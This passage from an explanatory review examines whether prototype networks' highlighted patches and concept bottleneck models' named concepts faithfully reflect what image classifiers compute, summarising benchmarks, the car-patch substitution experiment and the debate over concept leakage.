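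Misplaced boxes can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues used outlines of the birds to count the cases where less than 5% of the highlighted area was on the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matched test patches seemed to lie in the background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, leaving only one such prototype. A developer who trusted the boxes might have needlessly discarded about a third of the model's prototypes.

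That doesn't mean the ProtoTree used only the bird, because a patch passed this test if as little as 5% of it touched the outline. Some of the apparent bias was also real, since 16.6% of test patches for the ProtoPNet with VGG19 still missed the bird under PRP, down from 23.3%. Imprecise boxes can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which the boxes didn't show that ProtoPNet was relying on an image artefact unrelated to the task.

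Wolf and colleagues found a much larger gap between enlarged maps and their own alternative, which uses Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the score across all combinations of other pixels that might be present. The values add up to the image's score minus the score for a blank image, and a pixel with no effect gets zero. Computing the values exactly would take impossibly many runs, so Wolf and colleagues approximate them.

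They took the training image behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero by construction, and removed the pixels that each method ranked highest. On birds, the resulting change measured 0.0004 for enlarged maps and 3.7 for Shapley values. The corresponding figures were 0.002 and 1.9 on dogs, and 0.001 and 8.8 on chest X-rays. (The paper reports these as negative numbers.) The gap is partly a product of the test, which uses raw distances and removes pixels in the order of their calculated effect on those distances. Still, removing the pixels highlighted by the enlarged maps made almost no difference.

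On the X-rays, nearly all the enlarged prototype maps highlighted the background, while the Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs, along with the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues note that a clinician would learn nothing about the model from the enlarged maps.

The two studies seem to disagree about how local the matches are, but both can be right. Wolf and colleagues conclude that prototypes draw on most of the image. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that, with a ResNet50 encoder, deleting less than 2% of a training photograph, chosen by PRP, cut the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes to below 20% of its original value. A score may collapse when a few crucial pixels disappear and still depend on many others. With VGG19, the same drop required deleting about 7% of the photograph, although VGG19 has the smaller receptive field. Receptive field size is therefore a poor guide to how much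 of a photograph a score depends on.

### Changing everything outside the box

A box can also be tested by changing the pixels outside it, which shouldn't affect the score if the score really comes from inside. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For every test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then kept the pixels inside the box fixed and searched in 40 small steps for the change to the pixels outside that would lower the score most.

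The benchmark reports four measures:

- *Activation change* is the fall in the prototype's highest score, as a percentage of its original value.
- *Location change* compares the box before and after. It is 1 minus the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together.
- *Rank change* counts how many more prototypes from other species now outscore the original one.
- *Accuracy change* is the difference in accuracy between the original and the altered photographs.

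Of the four models Sacha and colleagues tested, ProtoPNet did worst on everything but location, and TesNet did best overall. TesNet remained about as robust when they retrained it without its special training terms. They therefore suspect that its robustness comes from measuring similarity by projection instead of distance.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. Its model leaves a pretrained encoder unchanged and learns a fixed set of typical patch representations, called a codebook, to use as prototypes. InfoDisent, another model in the comparison, also leaves its encoder unchanged. ProtoViT, InfoDisent and the second version of ProtoQuant use vision transformers.

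| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoQuant (convolutional) | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7% | 67.2% |
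| ProtoQuant (transformer) | 0.07% | 20.3% | 0.2 | 85.2% | 84.9% |

(The paper also has a row for ProtoTree, but it repeats ProtoPNet's values in five of six columns, which looks like a copying error.)

Changing only pixels outside the box cut the score of ProtoPNet's best match by almost a quarter, so the score depends on what lies outside the box. This doesn't show how much the outside contributed in the original photograph, because the search looks for the most damaging change, and ordinary photographs don't contain such changes. A small change in activation is also weak evidence that the outside matters little, since a better search might have found a larger change.

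The other measures are harder to interpret. A bird's wing may lie outside the box for its head, so altering the pixels outside the box can legitimately change the scores of the wing prototypes, and therefore the ranking and the prediction. Similarly, the box can move because its edge depends on the top 10% of the map, and cells outside it may enter that group when their pixels change. Janusz and colleagues blame the location changes on inaccurate methods for drawing the maps. Whatever the cause, the box shown to the user moves by a fifth on ProtoQuant's transformer version while the score stays the same.

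Activation change can also mislead when it is used to compare models that calculate scores differently. ProtoQuant turns similarities into shares that add up to 1 at each patch, and exaggerates the differences so that the best match gets nearly all of the total. If two prototypes have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a patch, and the exaggeration factor is 20 (an invented value), the first gets a share of 0.9997. If its similarity then drops by 11%, to 0.8, its share drops by only 0.2%, to 0.9975. ProtoQuant's tiny activation changes may therefore partly reflect a score that responds little to changes in similarity, rather than an encoder that ignores the background.

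The small loss of accuracy is better evidence that ProtoQuant is stable, because users care about the answer regardless of the scale of the scores. But much of that stability may come from the encoder. Sacha and colleagues used ResNet34 for the older models, while ProtoQuant's convolutional version uses the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, and Janusz and colleagues attribute part of the stability to the encoder, which they left unchanged.

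InfoDisent shows why no single measure is enough. The location and score of its top prototype barely changed, yet accuracy fell by more than 16 points, so a user would have seen almost the same box and score next to a different predicted species.

### Better maps, smaller windows and exact sums

The simplest remedy is to keep the model and replace the enlarged map with one calculated through the encoder, as PRP does. A developer can add PRP to an existing model without retraining it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses PRP to draw all the prototypes in its software for comparing ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures.

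But PRP, SmoothGrad and approximate Shapley values are post-hoc methods, so they bring back the uncertainty that built-in explanations were supposed to remove. They also disagree with one another. One ProtoTree's test patches missed the bird in 0.5% of cases according to PRP, but in 14.5% according to SmoothGrad. Shapley maps have a firmer mathematical basis, but they spread over too much of the image to yield a compact patch, and Wolf and colleagues admit that they are harder to interpret.

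Sacha and colleagues change the training instead. Their method runs each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's active region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They also train on photographs in which random rectangles are grey or noisy. The measures improved for all four models, most for ProtoPNet and least for ProtoPool, and training took about 40% longer. The method does not rule out outside influence, so a developer still has to measure how much remains.

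A third approach limits how much of the image each cell can depend on. Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet uses an encoder with small receptive fields and draws the box around the exact receptive field of the best-matching cell. No change outside the box can affect that cell's score, so a search for such changes, like Sacha and colleagues', would find none. Carmichael and colleagues report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks.

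BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, applies the same principle without prototypes. It scores small windows of the photograph separately and combines the scores for each class, so a map of the scores shows how much evidence each window supplied.

A model that judges each limited window separately can't use the relation between distant parts, such as the length of a bird's legs compared with its neck. Limiting the window also guarantees only that the score comes from somewhere inside it. If a window contains an eye and a piece of twig, the score may come from either, and Carmichael and colleagues accept that nobody can verify how much each part of a window contributes. The approach is also hard to apply to standard vision transformers, where every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer.

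B-cos networks allow large receptive fields. Their layers are built so that, for any one photograph, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Each pixel contributes its value times its weight, and these contributions add up exactly to the output. A map of these contributions is therefore an exact summary of the computation for that photograph, whereas an enlarged map is only a guess about it.

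The weights, however, depend on the photograph. In its simplest form, a B-cos unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies it by the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights, so the output is largest when the two point in the same direction. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and two pixels have the values 3 and 4. The directions match, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. The map gives 1.8 points to the first pixel and 3.2 to the second.

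If we now set the second pixel to zero, the map implies that 1.8 should remain. But the inputs no longer point in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine drops to 0.6 and the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The map was exact for the original image but wrong about the effect of changing it. A B-cos map can show which pixels account for the score, but not how much lower the score would have been without them. It also doesn't show which property of the pixels mattered.

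There is little evidence on how these remedies compare. Baniecki and Biecek note that B-cos networks have been tested against post-hoc methods on ImageNet, a large general collection of images, but say they could not run the usual benchmarks on prototype models because they lacked prototype networks trained on ImageNet. ProtoQuant works on ImageNet, so such a comparison should now be feasible.

### Alike to the encoder, different to the eye

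Even if the score does come from the patch inside the box, a reader can't tell from the box or the score which feature the encoder matched. For example, that patch and the training patch beside it may both show a black wing with a white bar. The encoder may have matched the bar, the black color, the feather texture or something no person would notice, and the score would be the same in each case.

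Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this gap with two experiments on ProtoPNet. In the first, they added their crafted noise to a photograph. In the second, they put traces of JPEG compression, which most cameras use to shrink image files, into the training data. Both times the network produced matches that made no sense to a person.

The first experiment requires an attacker who can calculate the noise. The second is more worrying for ordinary use, because compression is very common and mostly removes detail that people don't notice. If one hospital saves its images at lower quality than another and also treats more serious cases, a network could unintentionally learn to match the traces of compression. The display would still show two patches of skin that look alike. Schlinge and colleagues say that Hoffmann and colleagues meant to raise awareness of the problem, not to reject prototype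 networks.

### Bird species recognised from patches of cars

Baniecki and Biecek replaced all the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches of cars. They used ProtoViT, which keeps the projection step, and first trained it on birds as usual. They then replaced each prototype with the patch closest to it in latent space from a collection of car photographs, and fine-tuned the model for ten rounds so that it could adjust to the new scores.

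For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species not among the 200 in the training data. The table shows accuracy on those 200 species, averaged over five runs.

| Encoder | Original bird patches | Patches of other bird species | Car patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

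The two larger encoders lost 1.5 and 2.5 points, and the smallest lost 6.7. Patches of unfamiliar birds caused almost as large a loss, so most of it did not come from using cars. For CaiT, car patches worked as well as bird patches.

But the explanations became absurd. For a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important feature was its eye's resemblance to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Black wings matched black car doors. The model used blue car parts to recognise lazuli buntings, which are bright blue.

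A bird classifier can work with car parts because its head uses a prototype only as a point in latent space from which the model measures similarity. If a car patch lies close to the old prototype, replacing one with the other changes the displayed image but hardly changes the scores. A more distant patch can still be useful, just as a hiker can work out their position from the distances to enough landmarks of any kind. With 2,000 reference points, a retrained head has plenty of distances to use.

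But the choice of car patches mattered. Baniecki and Biecek first tried a cruder method, assigning car photographs to bird species at random and letting the usual projection step pick patches from them. Accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 77.1%. The careful search for close matches recovered about nine points on average.

### What the car patches prove about ordinary models

Nobody would deploy a bird classifier with car prototypes, so the experiment matters only for what it shows about models that have not been tampered with.

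The firmest conclusion is that a prototype network's high accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes mean what their pictures suggest. The car model is about as accurate as the original on two encoders. Developers nonetheless often present accuracy next to attractive examples of a network's matches, as if the accuracy supported the examples.

It also weakens the case for projection, which Ma and colleagues defend and Carmichael and colleagues require of any proper prototype network. Even in the car model, every prototype corresponds to a real patch. Projection guarantees where the picture comes from, but not that it shows what the encoder compares. Omitting projection doesn't solve the problem either. PIP-Net has no projection and is therefore safe from this particular substitution, but its pictures are only examples of what activates a prototype.

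The experiment does not show that the original model matched birds for strange reasons. Its prototypes came from photographs of the right species, and an eye may well have matched an eye because both were round, dark and ringed with feathers. Baniecki and Biecek searched a large collection for the closest car patches, and a search like that will find some coincidental matches. Training on bird photographs also did not penalize the encoder for placing car parts near bird parts in latent space. All three encoders had trained on ImageNet beforehand, but the bird training could overwrite what they had learned there. A user of the ordinary model needs to know how the encoder places one bird's eye in relation to another's, and we can infer little about that from a headlight being close to an eye.

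Some of the matches make sense, such as blue plumage with blue paint. A person who saw that pair would probably guess correctly that the model had matched the colour. If the pair were two blue birds, the same person might think the model had recognised the shape of the wing. The car patches expose a shortcut that bird patches would have hidden, which makes the experiment relevant to ordinary models too. It shows that colour alone can produce a strong match, but not how often it does.

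Baniecki and Biecek conclude more harshly that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and see no reason to prefer them to black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Their experiment supports the first claim for the pictures but not for the scoring sheet, which stays exact even in the car model. A developer can make up for unreliable pictures by testing what each prototype responds to, but a clinician in a hurry will rely on the pictures. Baniecki and Biecek also found that a tampered model can keep showing innocuous explanations, so such explanations don't prove that a model is untampered.

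PIP-Net's training is meant to close the gap by teaching the encoder to assign the same prototypes to corresponding patches in two altered versions of each photograph. The encoder learns to ignore the alterations the developer chose, but it can still match patches that look different in other ways. In Baniecki and Biecek's experiments, PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, although the design is supposed to recognise images unlike its training data.

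Another option is to state what the match is based on. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe a method that alters one visual property of a photograph at a time, such as its hue, texture, shape or contrast, and records how much each prototype's score changes. If changing the hue lowers the score but changing the texture does not, the display can label the match as one of colour. The method changes the whole photograph, so it works even when the box is wrong. But it covers only the properties its designers thought of, and a list that omits compression would miss Hoffmann and colleagues' second case.

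LucidPPN has one branch for colour and another for shape and texture, so the display can report which of them supplied the match. Janusz and colleagues report that, with the ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, LucidPPN is 81.5% accurate on birds, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net and 88.4% for the ordinary network. On cars it reaches 91.6%, above PIP-Net's 88.2% and less than a point below the ordinary network. A developer can therefore find out whether a match rests on colour with almost no loss of accuracy on cars, but on birds accuracy is nearly seven points lower. The user still has to guess which shape or texture the encoder matched within the second branch.

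## Do a model's named concepts mean what their names say?

A concept model describes features in words, so users don't have to guess which feature the encoder matched, as they do with a prototype network's pictures. But the words come from whoever labelled the training data, and ordinary training doesn't prevent leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the named concept. For example, a "black wings" score might also carry information about rocks.

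Researchers agree that this leakage happens but disagree about how much it matters. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues regard a leaky model as unsafe for critical decisions (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts is rarely long enough to determine the answer (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). Both sides have good evidence, but it supports narrower claims than the ones they make.

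### From photograph to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues gave the design its standard form in 2020 and called it the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Its head receives only the concept scores, so they are the bottleneck between the photograph and the answer. In their version of the bird data, the head predicts one of 200 species from the scores for 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "black wings".

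Developers can train the two stages, encoder and head, in three ways:

| Training | What the encoder learns to predict | What the head learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The human concept labels | The human concept labels |
| Sequential | The human concept labels | The encoder's scores |
| Joint | The concept labels and the answer, together | The encoder's scores |

Joint training minimises a single total:

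total error = λ × concept error + answer error

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary black box.

Only joint training rewards the encoder for putting extra information into the concept scores. In sequential training, the head can still learn to use any extra information the scores happen to contain. In independent training, the head is trained on true concept values, so it can't learn to do this.

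The form of the scores matters too. A soft model passes probabilities between 0 and 1 to the head, a logit model passes unbounded numbers, and a hard model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on.

CBMs are attractive in practice mainly because a person can correct them. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 and the wings are brown, the user sets the score to 0 and the head recalculates the answer. A correction can also work as a hint. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be very hard to convey by editing pixels.

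A logit model has no obvious number for "certainly present". Developers usually use the 95th percentile of the concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent", according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025).

### A perfect score for spots

Suppose a model has to tell leopards from cheetahs in photographs split evenly between the two species, and its only concept is "spots". Both animals have spots, so knowing that an animal has spots can't help. But the model scores every leopard 0.9 on "spots" and every cheetah 0.7.

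The model scores every leopard and cheetah above 0.5 for "spots", which counts as "present", so its concept accuracy is 100%. Its classification head has learned to answer "leopard" when the score is above 0.8 and "cheetah" when it is below, so its answers are all correct too. The display would read "leopard, because of the spots", which makes no sense because cheetahs also have spots.

Mutual information puts a number on what went wrong. It measures how far knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

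I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

H(B) is the uncertainty about B before A is known, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, both in bits. With two equally likely species, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The true concept is "yes" for every animal, so knowing it removes none of that uncertainty, and it carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the species. The score identifies the species, so it carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of which is leakage.

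If a user corrects the spots value for a cheetah from 0.7 to the true value, 1, the answer changes to "leopard" because the head's threshold is 0.8. Correcting the value for every photograph lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, although each correction is true.

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that a local biopsy can show, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the grade score. If it does, a clinician who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about metastases that the head receives.

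### Two kinds of leakage and three ways to measure them

Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's score and y for the correct answer. Task leakage means that the score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does:

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

Inter-concept leakage means that the score carries more information about some other concept j than the true concept does:

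I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

A true concept normally carries some information about the class and about other concepts, so only information beyond that amount counts as leakage. For example, hooked bills are more common in some species than others, and they may go together with black wings.

The first warnings came in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used maps of influential pixels to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that a head can exploit information in soft scores about other concepts or the answer. Neither result gave developers a reliable way to measure how much a particular model leaked, and three papers from 2025 tried to provide one.

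Parisini and colleagues turn the definitions into two scores that run from 0 to 1. The first, for task leakage, is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The "spots" score gets (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. Their inter-concept score, ICL, compares scores with scores:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The ICL definition of leakage differs slightly from the one above, which Espinosa Zarlenga uses. If the "black wings" and "hooked bill" scores both respond to rocks, they will be more strongly correlated than black wings and hooked bills are in real birds. Under ICL, this counts as leakage even if neither score has become better at predicting the other concept.

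Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use one quantity for the whole model:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the information the scores add about the answer once every true concept value is known. It excludes leakage that only moves information from one named concept to another, since the true values already include that information.

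One method estimates leakage, measured as mutual information, by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores, then comparing their errors. In artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell when the leakage fell. But it depended heavily on the type of classifier, and random forests often produced negative estimates, even though mutual information can't be negative. The method can probably rank models by leakage, but a single estimate means little on its own.

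The papers also disagree about whether a hard model can leak. Parisini and colleagues say it can't, while Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, report that it can, though less. They may have different models in mind, because Parisini and colleagues' hard model has also been trained independently. If an encoder wrongly predicts "black wings" mainly for one species, even its yes-or-no mistakes carry information about the species, and a head trained on those outputs could use it. Independent training uses the true concepts instead, so the head can't learn from the encoder's mistakes.

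### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

Parisini and colleagues produced something close to the extreme "spots" example. They trained two soft models on computer-generated pictures of solid shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both models had perfect accuracy on concepts and answers, to three decimal places.

They then replaced all the scores with the true concept values. The first model's accuracy did not drop, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points, to about a third. The second model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the replacement only rounded its scores to 0 or 1.

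Concept accuracy, which developers routinely report, therefore can't rule out severe leakage. CTL and ICL did separate the two models.

Across many soft and logit models, CTL also correlated with the accuracy lost after full correction, at 0.72 on birds and 0.49 on skin lesions. The correlations for an older leakage measure were 0.44 and −0.06. CTL is clearly better, but on skin lesions it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy between models, and deployers would most want to know about leakage in cases like this.

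Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage:

- *Too little weight on the concepts.* Raising λ reduces leakage, but never to zero, and above about 10 the model may fail to learn the task or begin to leak more again.
- *Scores with room to spare.* A yes-or-no concept needs one bit. A probability can hold more, and logit models leaked more than soft ones even at high λ.
- *Missing concepts.* After the researchers removed some of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.
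- *A head that is too simple.* If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum can't express, the encoder may learn to work the combination into the scores. This raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last of these complicates the usual advice to keep the head simple, because a weighted sum is easy to read but can make the numbers that go into it harder to interpret.

Missing concepts are the hardest problem to fix. On the skin lesions, a head trained on the true values of all 18 concepts was 99.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 84.0% with some concepts removed. Any higher accuracy must come from information outside the remaining concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't suit a concept model if no head can do well enough on the true concepts and no further concept labels are available.

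### The price of removing the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that a standard CBM has no real bottleneck, because training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from carrying other information. They propose penalizing any part of a score that the true concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A leopard and a cheetah would then both have "spots" scores near 3, and the head could no longer use that score to tell them apart.

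To test this, they left some relevant properties of the images out of the concept list and measured how much information the scores gave about those properties beyond what the true concepts give. The table shows this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about each property, averaged over properties, for a standard CBM and for one with the strongest penalty.

| Images | Extra information, standard | With penalty | Accuracy, standard | With penalty |
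|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (generated) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The standard model's perfect accuracy on Shapes3D came mostly from information outside its concepts. Two other designs, which restrict what reaches the prediction head after the concepts are scored, reached 29.7% accuracy, so those concepts seem able to support only about 30%. A user of the standard model would have seen correct answers displayed with concepts that could not have produced that accuracy.

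The penalty works very well when researchers control every property of the picture, but only partly on photographs, which are more like the data a deployer would have. It removed about a third of the extra information on bird photographs and hardly any on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy by two to four points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images.

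Some of the leftover information was irrelevant to the answer. On Shapes3D, for example, the standard model's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. Some leakage is therefore detail that the encoder never discarded, rather than information that training added to improve accuracy.

Corrections also worked better with the penalty. On some of the image collections, correcting many concepts in a standard CBM could increase its errors, as it did with the cheetahs. On AwA2, where all the models carried little extra information, corrections had almost the same effect on all of them.

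### Concepts that other AI models supply

Human concept labels are expensive, so many newer CBMs, known as label-free CBMs, don't use them. Instead, a language model proposes a list of concepts, and a model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, estimates which of those concepts each photograph contains.

This makes the name less certain from the start, because nobody has checked the labels the encoder learns from. It also makes leakage harder to measure, since all three 2025 measures need true concept values. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing label-free methods on datasets that do have human labels, and they expect these methods to leak similarly to sequential CBMs.

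In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the concepts behind a decision are in the picture and whether each concept's score responds to the right part of it. For the first test, they asked GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to each decision were visible. For the second, they checked whether the most active area of a post-hoc heatmap contained the relevant part, such as the tail for "barred red tail". They also blacked out that part and measured how much of the concept's score remained.

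| Model | Concepts visible, birds | Concepts visible, skin disease | Active area contains the part, birds | Active area contains the part, cars | Score left after deletion, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfCBM | 44.7% | 46.8% | 65.3% | 38.3% | 87.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2% | 50.5% | 53.8% | 20.9% | 90.4% |
| LCBM (Jeon and colleagues' own) | 76.6% | 53.3% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o failed to find more than half of LfCBM's leading concepts in the bird photographs. On skin disease, it found only 53% of the leading concepts for even the best model, so nearly half of the main reasons a clinician would read refer to something GPT-4o judged absent.

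These figures need some caution because GPT-4o makes mistakes too, probably more of them on skin disease than on birds, and Jeon and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own. The deletion figures also make the problem look worse than it is, because the scores pass through a function that turns a neutral value into 0.5. A score of 0.9 that lost all its support would still keep 56% of its size, though 90% is well above that.

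VLG-CBM's leading concepts were visible in the image much more often than LfCBM's, but its scores depended less on the places where those concepts appeared. A model can do this by recognising the species first and inferring the concepts from it. For example, an encoder that identifies a cormorant from its silhouette can score "black wings" correctly without using the wings. The standard bird data encourage this because they give every species one fixed set of concepts.

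Such a score is accurate for ordinary cormorants but useless for an unusual one. It will still be high for a bird with the right silhouette and the wrong wings, even though the wings are what a user would want the model to detect.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't dispute that scores leak, but he argues that leakage isn't always bad. His argument starts with the concepts missing from a model's concept set. A set is complete if the photograph x adds almost no information about the answer y once the concepts c are known, or I(y; x | c) ≈ 0. Real sets are almost never complete, because labels cost money and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that has to identify reptiles without the concept "scales" must get the missing information from somewhere else or be less accurate.

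He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that each concept's representation splits into a part c̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With r for all the remainders together and the subscript −i for "all except i", the conditions are

- sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)
- localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

The first requires the remainders to contain everything relevant that the concepts miss. The second requires a concept's contribution to the answer to come from the part that a correction changes, so that correcting the concept has the effect it should.

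The "spots" score fails the second condition because a single number encodes both the concept and the leaked species. Correcting the score therefore erases the species information that the head relies on. If that information were in a separate number, a user could set "spots" to 1 without causing the head to classify every cheetah as a leopard.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer after every concept score has been replaced with its true value. This trains the head to answer correctly from the true concepts plus whatever the replacements leave in place.

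His main experiment uses a random quarter of the bird data's concept groups, which gives 22 named concepts instead of 112. He compares an independent CBM that has only these 22 concepts with a hybrid model that has 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concept scores. The unnamed activations form a side channel, a route from the photograph to the head that bypasses the concepts.

| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid with the extra training term |
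|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept quality (ROC-AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared entries among the five largest weights per species | 4.45 | 4.31 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a photograph with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The last row compares each model with an independent CBM, which for the first column comes from a different training run. For a typical species, the hybrid's five largest weights were almost the same as the independent CBM's, although they could have been on any of the hybrid's 522 inputs.

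The hybrid also became more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts. Without the extra term, it barely responded to corrections and shared only 2.01 of its top five weights with the independent model. A developer who adds a side channel without suitable training may therefore get a model that users can't easily correct.

When he repeated the test with all 112 concepts, every leaky model responded to corrections, though some much less than others. The training term also helped on four more datasets, including an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts and CIFAR-10 with label-free concepts. It helped much less where a correction overwrites the leaked information. On the animal dataset, soft joint models trained with the term started with higher accuracy than the independent CBM, then lost accuracy as corrections were made.

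### What the hybrid model proves

The hybrid is a counterexample to the claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections fail. Espinosa Zarlenga is also right that a model with an incomplete concept set needs information from outside that set to reach high accuracy. Parisini and colleagues' own figures for skin lesions imply the same.

But he goes further and asks why anyone who considers the independent CBM interpretable should not say the same of the hybrid. The overlap in weights doesn't settle that, because it covers only the five largest. Suppose five named concepts contribute 2 points each to a species and 500 unnamed activations contribute 0.05 each. The named concepts would fill the top five places, but the unnamed activations would supply 25 of the 35 points. The unnamed activations also have no fixed range, so a small weight may multiply a large value. A user needs to know what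 share of the total comes from named concepts, which the weight ranking doesn't show. Guide Labs set a similar coverage condition for its language model.

The unnamed share seems large, because the hybrid was almost 26 points more accurate than the independent model with the same 22 concepts. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

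Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model with an incomplete concept set, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining which species the bird actually is. The independent CBM calculates its prediction from 22 scores alone, so they explain that prediction completely, even when it is wrong, but they can't fully explain the bird's actual species. The hybrid identifies species more accurately, but its 22 scores explain its predictions less completely.

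A good response to corrections also doesn't show that a score means what its name says. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 of its internal values, and applied the correction term during training but didn't train those values to predict concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, but without them its values matched the concepts with an ROC-AUC of only 80.8%. He presents this as a sign that the correction term encourages localisation, and it is. It also shows that a head can make good use of a value that a person writes in even when the encoder's own value is a much poorer guide to the concept.

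Parisini and colleagues had already warned that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak, although a bad response does prove leakage. They found a specific reason in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of the lists, and on birds and one artificial dataset, the list for the true state carried more information about the answer than the list for the false state. When a user supplies the right concept value, accuracy may therefore improve partly because the correction selects the more informative list. The hybrid can't leak in quite this way, because a correction there only sets the concept to 0 or 1.

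The critics also overreach when they call leaky models uninterpretable without saying what a user loses. In the "spots" model the named score itself is misleading, whereas a hybrid's named scores may be sound and its explanation merely incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls both problems "leakage", which makes his defence look broader than it is. His evidence is strongest for side channels and gives little support to a "tumour grade" score that also encodes metastases without showing it. He also sets aside the risk that leaked information includes shortcuts that fail in a new hospital, arguing that all deep networks share this risk. They do, but people choose concept models partly in the hope of catching such shortcuts.

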